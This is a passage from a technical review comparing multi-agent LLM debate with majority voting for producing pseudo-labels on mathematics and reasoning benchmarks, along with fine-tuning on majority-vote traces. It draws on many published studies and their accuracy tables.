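| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.3 | 92.7 |
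| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM-Plus | 61.8 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 64.2 | 69.7 | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Plus | 68.6 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 76.0 |

The GSM8K rows support the conclusion. Going from one agent to three raised the smallest model's score by 12.4 points, and adding four more raised it by only 1.4. The GSM-Plus rows are too erratic to support much. Adding a fourth agent lowered the 7B model's score by four points and adding a seventh raised it by almost five, changes that are hard to attribute to chance on a test of 2,400 problems. Ties might explain the dips at four and six agents, but not the low score with five. The paper also gives two different scores, 72.3% and 77.3%, for what appears to be the same team of three 14B agents.

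Subramaniam and colleagues compared three agents with five, using GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 (a four-billion-parameter model from Microsoft) on three kinds of mathematics problem. Five agents did better in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Three seems a sensible default, and a developer with spare computing time could try five.

There is less evidence on the number of revisions. A limit of five matters mostly for weak models, because stronger ones tend to agree sooner. Three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 3.2 revisions on GSM-Plus and scored 25.0%, about the same as one copy answering alone.

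### What each agent reads

Agents can read one another's full traces, summaries of them, or only the final answers. Subramaniam and colleagues use summaries. A separate model call summarizes the other agents' traces for each reader, so three agents and two rounds take nine calls instead of six. When they replaced the summaries with full traces, GPT-3.5's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 60.6% to 51.7%, and three open models lost between 2.3 and 5.8 points. These agents had already been fine-tuned on debate data, so the loss might be different in a first debate between copies without that fine-tuning.

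In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, showing agents only each other's answers used 4,522 tokens per question, and the majority vote was right 77.2% of the time. Showing the reasoning as well used 7,019 tokens and raised accuracy only to 77.4%. If the aim is only to get a label, the answers may be enough.

An agent should also be able to see its own earlier answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that when experimenters hid or removed that answer, the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in to the others rose from 8% to 89%. The order of the peers' solutions may matter too. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed the most confident peer's solution first and found that agents favoured it, but Hao and colleagues found little effect of order on graduate-level science questions.

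### When agents abandon a right answer

The main fault in these debates is that agents give up correct answers for wrong ones. Srivastava and colleagues noticed this when they read debates that used Du and colleagues' original prompt. Agents often copied wrong solutions that were stated confidently. When two solutions conflicted, they also tended to prefer the longer one, even if its logic was weaker.

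Across three models and two tests, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents with a right answer abandoned it between 6.9% and 70.0% of the time. The highest figure came from Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, where the longer prompt itself seems to have confused the agents and conformity was probably not the main reason. Those agents agreed with one another less after debating than after revising alone, and their accuracy also fell when the experimenters showed them traces from unrelated problems.

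Qwen2.5-7B's behavior is closer to the usual description of conformity. On the same problems, its agents adopted the most common peer answer 73.4% of the time when they saw nine peers' answers and 69.4% when they saw two. Average agreement reached 83.5%, compared with 73.0% when the agents revised alone, but the final vote was slightly less accurate. An agreement threshold chosen on independent samples would therefore be too lenient for labels from a debate.

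An agent that changes its answer after reading others' answers might have changed it anyway. Hao and colleagues tested this by letting the same agents reconsider the same questions without seeing their peers' answers. The agents changed their answers in 37% of 5,200 cases. In the 3,277 cases where they did not, they switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time once they saw what the others had chosen. Slightly more of those switches corrected a wrong answer (349) than replaced a right one with a wrong one (295), and the other 316 went from one wrong answer to another.

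Its direction depends heavily on how many peers are right. In another test, the experimenters chose the four peer answers themselves and measured how often the agent then answered correctly.

| Correct peers, out of four | Agent answers correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer seldom persuades an agent when three other peers are wrong, and real debates often lack even one correct peer. In the main experiment, among agents that started out wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone, 49% had no correct peer and only 11% faced a correct majority. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) similarly reports that agents are most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shares it. Debates like this will therefore often just enlarge the initial majority.

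Agents can be more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when a bad argument accompanies it. Hao and colleagues selected cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to sway and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone, 78% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87% when it came with a plausible but mistaken solution. The mistaken solution made all three models they tested more likely to adopt the answer, but the generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt it.

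Agents that switch to the majority answer may not have been persuaded by it. *Silent Dissent* examined the models' activations and found that agents which had joined the majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. When three agents give the same answer at the end of a debate, some may therefore have only conformed.

### The Reflect-Critique-Refine prompt

Srivastava and colleagues wrote a prompt, Reflect-Critique-Refine, to make copying harder. Each agent must state why its own answer could be wrong, then name a specific flaw in each of two other agents' solutions. It may then change its answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning.

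In three-agent debates across eight models, the new prompt raised average accuracy over the original by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.7 on GSM-Plus and 0.7 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The largest gain was 7.9 points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM-Plus. The rate of switches to another agent's wrong answer without new reasoning fell by more than half on GSM-Plus, from 0.28 to 0.13. These levels are hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure as a share of agents in one place and a share of debates in another.

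The prompts in the paper's appendix are looser than its description of the method. Under these prompts, each agent has to look for errors in all the solutions, then defend its answer, correct it or explain why it agrees with another agent's. The prompts do not require exactly two critiques or a new step. If the experiments used these versions, the gains came from a fairly ordinary request to check the work.

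Telling agents to be independent seems to help less. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction in the 20% of cases where an agent seemed most likely to switch. Switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. An instruction like this discourages good corrections as well as bad ones. Reflect-Critique-Refine prompts agents to give a reason, which may be why it did better.

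### Copies of one model or a mixture

Different models might make different mistakes, which would give the agents more to correct. Srivastava and colleagues tried many combinations of models. The table compares the GSM8K results of six mixed pairs with those of two copies of each model in the pair, all at the default settings.

| Mixed pair | Mixed pair's accuracy | Two copies of the weaker | Two copies of the stronger |
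|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3B | 76.4% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| Qwen 3B and Phi 3.8B | 87.4% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B | 92.2% | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 3B | 82.7% | 70.9% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3B and Llama 8B | 78.5% | 74.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 0.5B and Qwen 1.5B | 62.4% | 47.4% | 70.9% |

Only the first pair beat two copies of its stronger member. On GSM-Plus, both pairs from different families did, while all four same-family pairs again fell short. The same-family pairs combine different sizes of one model, so some of their disadvantage may come from the gap in ability rather than the shared family.

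The paper concludes that adding a weaker agent "neither helps nor seriously harms". That is fair when the comparison is with the stronger model alone, since Qwen 1.5B scored 62.8% by itself and 62.4% alongside Qwen 0.5B. But pairing Qwen 1.5B with a second copy of itself would have given 70.9%, which is 8.5 points higher than the mixed pair. The loss can be worse in larger teams. Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B and Phi 3.8B together scored 76.6%, about ten points below Phi alone.

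*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues for mixing models, using a method that picks one at random each time an agent writes. *PACE* (2026) re-examined the first paper's results with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The mixture always beat the average of the two single-model versions, but in one of the debate designs it did worse than GPT-4o-mini in every role. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams only occasionally outperformed the best team made up of copies of one model.

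The most favourable result for mixing models comes from voting. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), pooled votes from several small models were substantially more accurate than the best of those models alone, but debate added no accuracy for the same amount of compute. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than the number of model families. A developer choosing a third agent should generally take the most accurate model available, even if it is another copy of one already in use, and mix families only among models of similar ability.

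### Different models, same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of mixing them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to build a team that is both accurate and varied.

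Shared errors can make a large panel's majority vote less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

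By the formula for correlated votes, some panels are worth far fewer independent votes than they have members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.39. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes three votes worth about 1.2. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between three models' errors in stock predictions. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their votes had been independent.

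Correlations this high may not carry over to mathematics, because an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once, whereas an arithmetic slip may affect just one model. A developer can check by running the candidate models on a few hundred problems with known answers and counting how often two models give the same wrong answer.

How votes are counted also matters when a team has more agents from one model family than from others. Suppose a team has three Qwen models, one Llama and one Phi. If the three Qwen models make the same mistake, they win a plain vote even when the other two are right. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family one vote, so Llama and Phi would win two to one. This method has no advantage over a plain vote when every family has the same number of agents.

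## Whether debate gives better labels than a plain vote

A debate takes more computation than a vote among the same number of agents, so a fair comparison has to give the vote more samples. A debate with three agents and two rounds, for example, should be compared with a vote over six independent samples. If the debate's final vote isn't right more often, the six-way vote is the better choice because it is simpler and uses less computation.

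Experimenters seldom let the two methods generate equal amounts of text. They usually compare a debate between three or five agents with a vote over three or five samples, so the debate generates at least twice as much text. When the debate does better, the extra text may be the reason. It is strong evidence against debate if the vote does better despite using less text.

### Why reading other answers can leave accuracy unchanged

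In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically that debate alone should not help. They represent an agent's belief as a weight for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose three identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong answer, so each is right 60% of the time. Their weights after one exchange depend on how many were right in the first round.

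| Right answers in the first round | How often this happens | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75.0% |

The last column averages exactly 60% when each case is weighted by how often it happens. A particular debate can make the agents more or less accurate, but the gains and losses cancel on average. Choi and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws can push the mixture either way, but the expected share of each colour never changes.

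In this example the label gets slightly worse. A vote over the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote over the second answers 64.2%. The agents are as accurate on average as before, but they now share updated weights and are more likely to be wrong together. A vote over six independent samples, with ties broken at random, would be right 68.3% of the time.

### When the argument fails

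The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. Agents that read only their neighbours may not, because they see different answers and their beliefs diverge.

Choi and colleagues extend the argument to groups of different agents. If all the agents read one another's answers and have the same total weight, each agent's accuracy can change, but the expected average stays the same. For example, if one agent is right 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, each with a total weight of 5, their expected accuracies after one exchange are 74.3% and 45.7%, which still average 60%.

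The average can move if the total weights differ. It rises to 61.2% if the better agent starts with a total weight of 10, and falls to 58.8% if the worse agent has the larger weight instead. An agent with a larger weight changes its answers less during debate, so a debate between different models can help when the more accurate models have the larger weights.

A more important assumption is that agents count answers without judging them, so a careful derivation carries the same weight as a lucky guess. Real agents read the reasoning, and their accuracy should rise if they recognise good arguments more often than they are persuaded by bad ones. The proof therefore applies to agents that lack this ability, and only experiments can show whether real agents have it.

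### Experiments where the vote won

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of questions. The debates in the table had two rounds of revision, so they used 15 generations per question, while the vote used five. The numbers are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Questions | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
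| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Average of five multiple-choice sets | 69.1 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Average of all seven | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 69.3 |

The vote did better than debate overall with a third of the generations. Most of its lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where the agents had to produce a number. On the multiple-choice sets the two methods were close, which still favours the vote because it needs fewer generations.

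The martingale argument does not explain the arithmetic result. A single Qwen agent was right 81.4% of the time, but the five agents averaged 54.0% after the first exchange. On GSM8K the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Choi and colleagues point out that average accuracy was nearly flat across the five rounds of revision, as the theory predicts, but that series starts after the first exchange and so leaves out the largest change. It is unclear why debate reduced accuracy in these two cases. One possible reason is that responses were limited to 512 tokens, and an agent that spends many of them discussing other solutions may not reach an answer.

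The theory fits the multiple-choice questions better. On every set of these questions, the first exchange changed Qwen's average accuracy by less than two points. Later rounds also changed it little, except on formal logic, where it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. In a more direct test, the experimenters ran the next round of a debate five times from the same starting point. On formal logic, the average accuracy across these runs was within about two points of the accuracy before that round.

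Larger models did not change the conclusion much. With three GPT-4 agents, a vote and a debate with one revision scored within a point of each other on four sets of questions. When Qwen agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate did better than the vote on professional medicine, but by only five questions out of 272.

Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the debate. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the previous majority kept it. In another, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30%. Both raised Qwen's average to 76.3% after two revisions, still slightly below the plain vote. A third version used the answer key to lock an agent's response as soon as it was right, and reached 82.9% after five revisions. This result shows that agents often reach right answers during a debate and then abandon them, but the third version also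 gives every wrong agent several more attempts and stops it once its answer matches the key.

### How the answer-reading program can reverse the result

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how their programs extract answers. Choi and colleagues told each agent to put its final answer in a fixed format and compared this with an extraction method from Du and colleagues' earlier work. These are their GSM8K scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

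| Method of reading answers | One agent | Five-way vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Earlier method | 66.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% |

Debate scores eight points higher than a plain vote with the earlier method and five points lower with the fixed format. The low scores in the second row suggest that the program missed many correct answers. A debate gives agents another chance to write an answer the program can read, so what looks like better reasoning can be mainly better formatting.

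A vote that barely improves on a single agent can be a sign of this problem, but voting also adds little when a model is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on the rest.

### Settling on the first majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer another reason to doubt that debate will improve on a plain vote. In their model, an agent infers an underlying idea from the question and the other agents' answers, and bases its response on that idea. For each answer it reads, the agent multiplies the weight of each idea by the probability that the idea would have produced that answer. Similar answers favor the same idea, so enough of them will outweigh the question.

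They prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that the leading idea changes between rounds approaches zero. They also prove that the agents' expected final accuracy falls as more of them share a misconception. The first result concerns very large numbers of agents, so it does not show how quickly three agents will settle.

Estornell and Liu found the same tendency in experiments with smaller groups. They chose an answer at random and controlled how many of 11 responses gave it. Models were more likely to repeat the answer when more of the responses contained it. Because the choice was random, the answer's correctness cannot explain the effect. On three of the four question sets, debate also helped less when the first responses were similar.

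If agents do settle on the first majority, debate can raise their average accuracy without changing any labels. Suppose again that three agents are each right 60% of the time, so their first vote is right 64.8% of the time. If the minority always joins the majority, every agent ends up giving the winning answer. Their average accuracy rises to 64.8%, but the final vote is always the same as the first.

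For this reason, a gain over a single agent is weak evidence for debate. In Estornell and Liu's main results, six GPT-3.5 agents answered 88% of arithmetic questions correctly after debating, compared with 53% for one agent. Without a vote over the first answers, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the exchange between agents.

### Experiments where debate won

Subramaniam and colleagues compared debate with majority voting across four models and three kinds of problem, and debate did better in all 12 comparisons. The table shows the results for MATH, where each test used 500 problems.

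| Model | One agent | Three-way vote | Debate, three agents and two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 46.8% | 47.2% | 51.6% |

Most of these scores have a standard error of about two points, so a single gap of four points could be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for debate winning all 12 comparisons, even though the tests share problems. The larger difficulty is that these debates used nine model calls and the vote only three. A vote over six or nine samples might have closed some of the gap.

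The voting gains are also unusually small. Voting over three samples raised Phi-3's score on MATH by 1.6 points and LLaMA-3's by 0.4. Unreadable answers could explain this, as they seem to in the GSM8K comparison, but so could samples that tended to be right or wrong on the same problems. The two papers' results also conflict on arithmetic. Subramaniam and colleagues found that Phi-3 scored 96.2% with debate and 91.8% with voting, while in the other paper Qwen scored 23 points lower with debate than with voting on very similar problems.

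Srivastava and colleagues give three-way vote results in an appendix, and these can be compared with the results of the three-agent debates in the same paper. Each cell shows the vote's accuracy, then the debate's.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.8 / 75.1 | 52.1 / 53.3 | 73.6 / 72.1 | 69.6 / 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.3 / 87.6 | 64.1 / 68.0 | 84.1 / 86.3 | 76.9 / 75.2 |
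| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 / 92.4 | 70.5 / 75.0 | 91.2 / 91.7 | 82.9 / 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.1 / 94.8 | 72.5 / 72.3 | 94.2 / 94.8 | 82.2 / 83.1 |

Debate is ahead in 10 of the 16 cells, usually by a point or two. Its largest leads are on GSM-Plus, for the 3B and 7B models, but they almost disappear when a fourth agent joins the debate. But the paper also gives an alternative figure of 77.3% for the 14B team on GSM-Plus, which would put debate almost five points ahead there too.

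On CommonsenseQA, the majority vote beat debate for seven of the nine models that Srivastava and colleagues tested, including models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families. Overall, the results suggest that debate gives a small benefit on harder mathematics and none on commonsense questions, before accounting for the extra text that debate generates.

### Separating the debate from the vote

To see what debate contributed, a developer needs to compare the accuracy of a majority vote over the agents' first answers with the accuracy of a vote over their final answers. If a paper gives only single-agent accuracy and the accuracy of the final vote, the developer can still calculate how much a vote alone could have added.

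Suppose each of three independent samples is right with probability p. The vote is right if at least two samples are right. If only one is right, it can win only by a random choice among three different answers. Adding these cases gives a probability of at most

p × (1 + p(1 − p)).

The expression in brackets is never larger than 1.25, so a three-way vote can improve average accuracy by at most a quarter. The table applies that limit to some of the untrained models that Samanta and colleagues tested with three agents and two rounds.

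| Model and problems | One agent | Most a three-way vote could reach | Final vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | 7.7% | 9.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen-2B, MathQA | 5.0% | 6.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 57.3% | 71.7% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3B, MathQA | 23.9% | 29.8% | 21.6% |

Voting cannot explain the results for Qwen-2B. Voting's maximum accuracy would be higher if the program ignored unfinished answers, which are common when responses have to fit in 256 tokens. But even a perfect selector, one that found the right answer whenever any of the three samples contained it, would reach only about 21% accuracy on MATH and 14% on MathQA. If the debates' first answers were about as accurate as the single-agent ones, the second round must have produced many new right answers. Some of the gain may have come from agents finishing solutions that the length limit had cut off, since each agent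 could read its own partial solution and two others.

With Llama-3B, by contrast, a vote over the agents' first answers could have produced all of the eight-point gain over a single agent on GSM8K. The debate itself could even have lowered accuracy, with the gain from voting hiding the loss. On MathQA, the final vote was slightly less accurate than a single agent, by only about 11 problems in 500.

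### Teaching agents to judge each other's work

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds private critique, an agent's own assessment of the solutions, to the martingale model. An agent still updates its weights by counting the other agents' answers, but it also adds weight according to this assessment. If the assessment favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does, expected accuracy rises.

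In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose each agent's critique adds two more units of weight. If it places 60% of them on the right answer, the agent's expected accuracy stays at 60%. If it places 90% of them there, expected accuracy rises to

(3 + 1.8 + 1.8) / 10 = 66%,

where the first 1.8 is the expected number of right answers among the three agents and the second is the contribution of the critique. With the same advantage in later rounds, the next two gains would be 4 points and 3 points, because each new assessment is a smaller share of the total weight. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more correlated, which weakens the final vote. Accuracy can therefore rise for a round or two and then fall, a pattern that Liu and colleagues observed on three of their four mathematics tests.

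They then trained models to produce better critiques with self-debate reinforcement learning. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the method selects two of them. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other the second most common. The model receives one as its own earlier solution and the other as another agent's, and must identify where they conflict, find the mistakes, and defend or change its answer. Training rewards both the first solutions and these second responses when their answers match the ground-truth label.

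The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems. The scores are averages over MATH-500, one year of AMC problems and two years of AIME problems, with five agents and one revision.

| Model | Training | First vote | Vote after debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-debate | 34.1% | 35.8% | +1.7 |
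| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 52.8% | 52.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-debate | 54.2% | 57.7% | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 54.2% | 53.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-debate | 56.7% | 61.6% | +4.9 |

With ordinary training, debate changed accuracy by less than a point on average, roughly as expected from the martingale argument. After self-debate training, debate added more, especially for the larger models. Better first answers cannot explain this gain, because after a shorter training run, Qwen3-4B's first vote was a point less accurate than the ordinary model's, but its vote after debate was almost three points more accurate.

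These debates used ten traces per problem. Liu and colleagues also measured votes over 32 samples on the AMC and AIME problems, and those votes beat the debates in 26 of 27 comparisons. The votes had the advantage of more than three times as many traces, and the two sets of scores came from different evaluation code. On MATH-500, however, votes over only four samples scored within 1.3 points of the ten-trace debates in every case.

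Qwen3-8B with self-debate training scored 33.3% on the 2024 AIME problems with a five-way vote, 37.9% after debate and 43.4% with a 32-way vote. A ten-way vote would probably score between 33.3% and 43.4%, so it could be better or worse than debate.

The training also needs an answer key, which a developer making pseudo-labels lacks for the problems to be labelled. The developer could train the critique on mathematics and use it elsewhere, but the evidence for this is weak. On four sets of questions outside mathematics, debate raised the self-debate model's average by only 0.2 points and lowered the ordinary model's by 1.2 points. The training seems to have prevented some harm without making debate clearly worthwhile.

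### When debate is worth its cost

When compute is limited, it is better to draw more independent samples before trying debate. Extra samples reliably make the voted label more likely to match the answer the model would give most often, and they avoid the risk that agents will abandon right answers during debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* compared the two methods at equal compute and found that debate did not improve accuracy.

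Debate is more promising when extra samples have stopped changing the winner of the vote. If the winning answer is wrong, debate could still correct it if at least one agent finds the right answer and the others can recognise why it is right. Problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find are good candidates. Debate may also help a weak model that often leaves its work unfinished, but a longer response limit would take less compute and is worth trying first.

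Debate may also be useful for the traces it produces. Samanta and colleagues report better results from training on debates than on single-round votes, which could be true even if debate's labels were no more accurate than those from a vote.

A developer can find out which method gives better labels for a particular model by testing both on a few hundred problems with known answers. The first round of a three-agent debate supplies three independent samples, and adding three more gives a six-way vote that uses about as much generated text as the debate. The comparison depends only on the problems where the two methods give different labels. Suppose that on 300 problems the debate alone is right on 25 and the six-way vote alone is right on 10. The debate is then five percentage points more accurate, and if the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2%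 of the time. If the counts were 18 and 17, the debate would have no clear advantage, and the developer should use the vote.

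## Fine-tuning on the traces that match the vote

The simplest way to use the labels is SFT on the majority traces, with the minority traces left out.

### What the training changes

A trace is a sequence of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, written in response to a problem x. SFT adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁),

summed over every token of every kept trace, where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the problem and the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a token with probability 0.1 adds 2.30, so training changes the model most where a kept trace took an unlikely step.

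There are few such steps, because the model wrote the traces itself. If a developer sampled at temperature 1 and trained on every trace, the first updates would cancel out on average, since the samples already follow the model's distribution. The useful signal comes from the filter. If six of ten traces end in 27 and the developer keeps only those six, training moves probability towards 27. If all ten end in 27, the filter removes none of them, so the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

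Samanta and colleagues, who include SFT as a baseline, got better results from methods that also train on the minority traces.

Keeping every majority trace also gives more weight to problems with higher agreement. With 32 samples, a problem with 90% agreement supplies about 29 traces and one with 40% agreement supplies about 13. Huang and colleagues found that wrong majority answers on the GSM8K training questions tended to have less support, so this weighting reduces the influence of wrong labels. It also fills the training set with problems the model already solves.

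### The gains for PaLM in 2022

Huang and colleagues trained PaLM-540B separately on six sets of questions: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, DROP (reading comprehension with numbers), OpenBookQA (school science) and two parts of ANLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each vote in the table uses 32 traces.

| Questions | One trace, before | Vote, before | One trace, after | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
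| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

On GSM8K, a single trace from the trained model was almost as accurate as a majority vote over 32 traces from the original model, and on three of the other datasets it was more accurate. Voting still improved accuracy after training, and a vote over five traces from the trained model was more accurate than one over 32 from the original.

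Most of the GSM8K gain depended on the reasoning in the traces. When Huang and colleagues trained PaLM only to give the majority answer, single-trace accuracy rose to 61.6% instead of 73.5%. Accuracy also rose less, to 66.2%, when PaLM wrote the training questions itself, modelled on ten real ones.

They also trained one model on all six sets together and tested it on other tasks. On the three that least resembled the training data, it gained between 1.0 and 3.2 points. It gained 10.4 points on ANLI-A1, but the training data included the other two parts of ANLI.

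UL2, the much weaker model, gained little. Its single-trace accuracy on GSM8K went from 5.4% to 6.1%, and on ANLI-A2 it fell slightly.

### Later results with smaller models

Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, repeated the method with a recent four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 83 AMC problems. Average accuracy on those same problems rose only from 66.0% to 66.5%, although a majority vote over 32 traces was right on 83.1% of them. The small training set may partly explain the small gain, since PaLM was trained on thousands of GSM8K questions. Stronger versions of the method still scored below the alternatives the researchers tested.

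Khanbayov and Kurban found that training a model on its majority answers can make its majority vote less accurate. They drew each of 250 charts in eight styles, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, the same question about each version, and trained it on its most common answer. In all five runs, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 4 to 21 points on the chart types used in training and by 10 to 27 points on two types left out. Agreement among the model's answers on the types left out rose in every run.

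Before training, the chart model's vote was right about 70% of the time, not far below PaLM's 74.4% on GSM8K, so the share of wrong labels alone doesn't explain the difference from PaLM. But the chart model's mistakes were more concentrated, and its majority answer was already wrong on some chart types, notably scatter plots. The training target may also have contributed, because the chart model learned from majority answers while PaLM also learned from full reasoning traces.

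### Separate generators and critics

Repeating SFT on a single model's majority traces tends to stop improving the model after a round or two. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, since the majority traces often resemble one another in style and method. They instead train several copies of the model on different data, a method they call multiagent finetuning.

Three copies become generation agents, which write the first-round traces. Three more become critic agents, which read the first answers and summaries of the other agents' solutions, then write the second-round traces.

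Each generator trains only on its own first-round traces, and only on those that match the final vote. Each critic trains on whole debates in which its final answer matches the vote. These fall into two groups, the debates in which the critic changed its partner generator's answer to the winning one and those in which it kept an answer that was already the winning one. A weight w sets the mixture:

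critic's training data = w × changed answers + (1 − w) × kept answers.

At w = 0.5, half the examples would be changes, even if changes were much rarer than that in the debates themselves.

The earlier debate about a discounted jacket and trousers, which ended on the correct $104, shows how the examples would divide up.

| Agent | First answer | Final answer | Example for the generator | Example for the critic |
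|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $156 | $104 | None | Changed answer |
| 2 | $104 | $104 | First trace | Kept answer |
| 3 | $74 | $104 | None | Changed answer |

The debate supplies the label, and the label then picks out a first-round trace that was right before any discussion.

The same rules can teach a critic to make an answer worse or to copy a mistake. In the earlier debate about the 8 pm flight, a critic would learn from the switch to the wrong answer as if it were a correction, while the agent with the right answer would supply no examples. Every changed answer in the critics' data is a switch to the winning answer, so the data doesn't show whether an agent corrected a mistake or only conformed.

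### What the group adds to a single model

Subramaniam and colleagues trained on 500 problems without using their answers and tested on 500 others. The MATH problems came from the three easiest of five difficulty levels. The table shows the effects of training and debate separately after one iteration of fine-tuning.

| Model, MATH | One model, untrained | One model, fine-tuned | Debate, untrained | Debate, copies of one fine-tuned model | Debate, separate generators and critics |
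|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 48.9% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 50.2% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 17.2% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 46.8% | 48.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

Phi-3 improves by 13.2 points from the first column to the last, but 7.8 of those points come from debate without any training. A fine-tuned Phi-3 answering alone gains 4.6 points, and the other models gain between 0.6 and 2.1. The standard errors are about two points, so most of these single-model gains could be chance.

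The results for a single model vary more on other problems. On GSM8K, Mistral rose from 35.6% to 51.2% after fine-tuning, nearly matching the 52.6% from debate among models that had not been fine-tuned. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.6% to 75.0% after fine-tuning.

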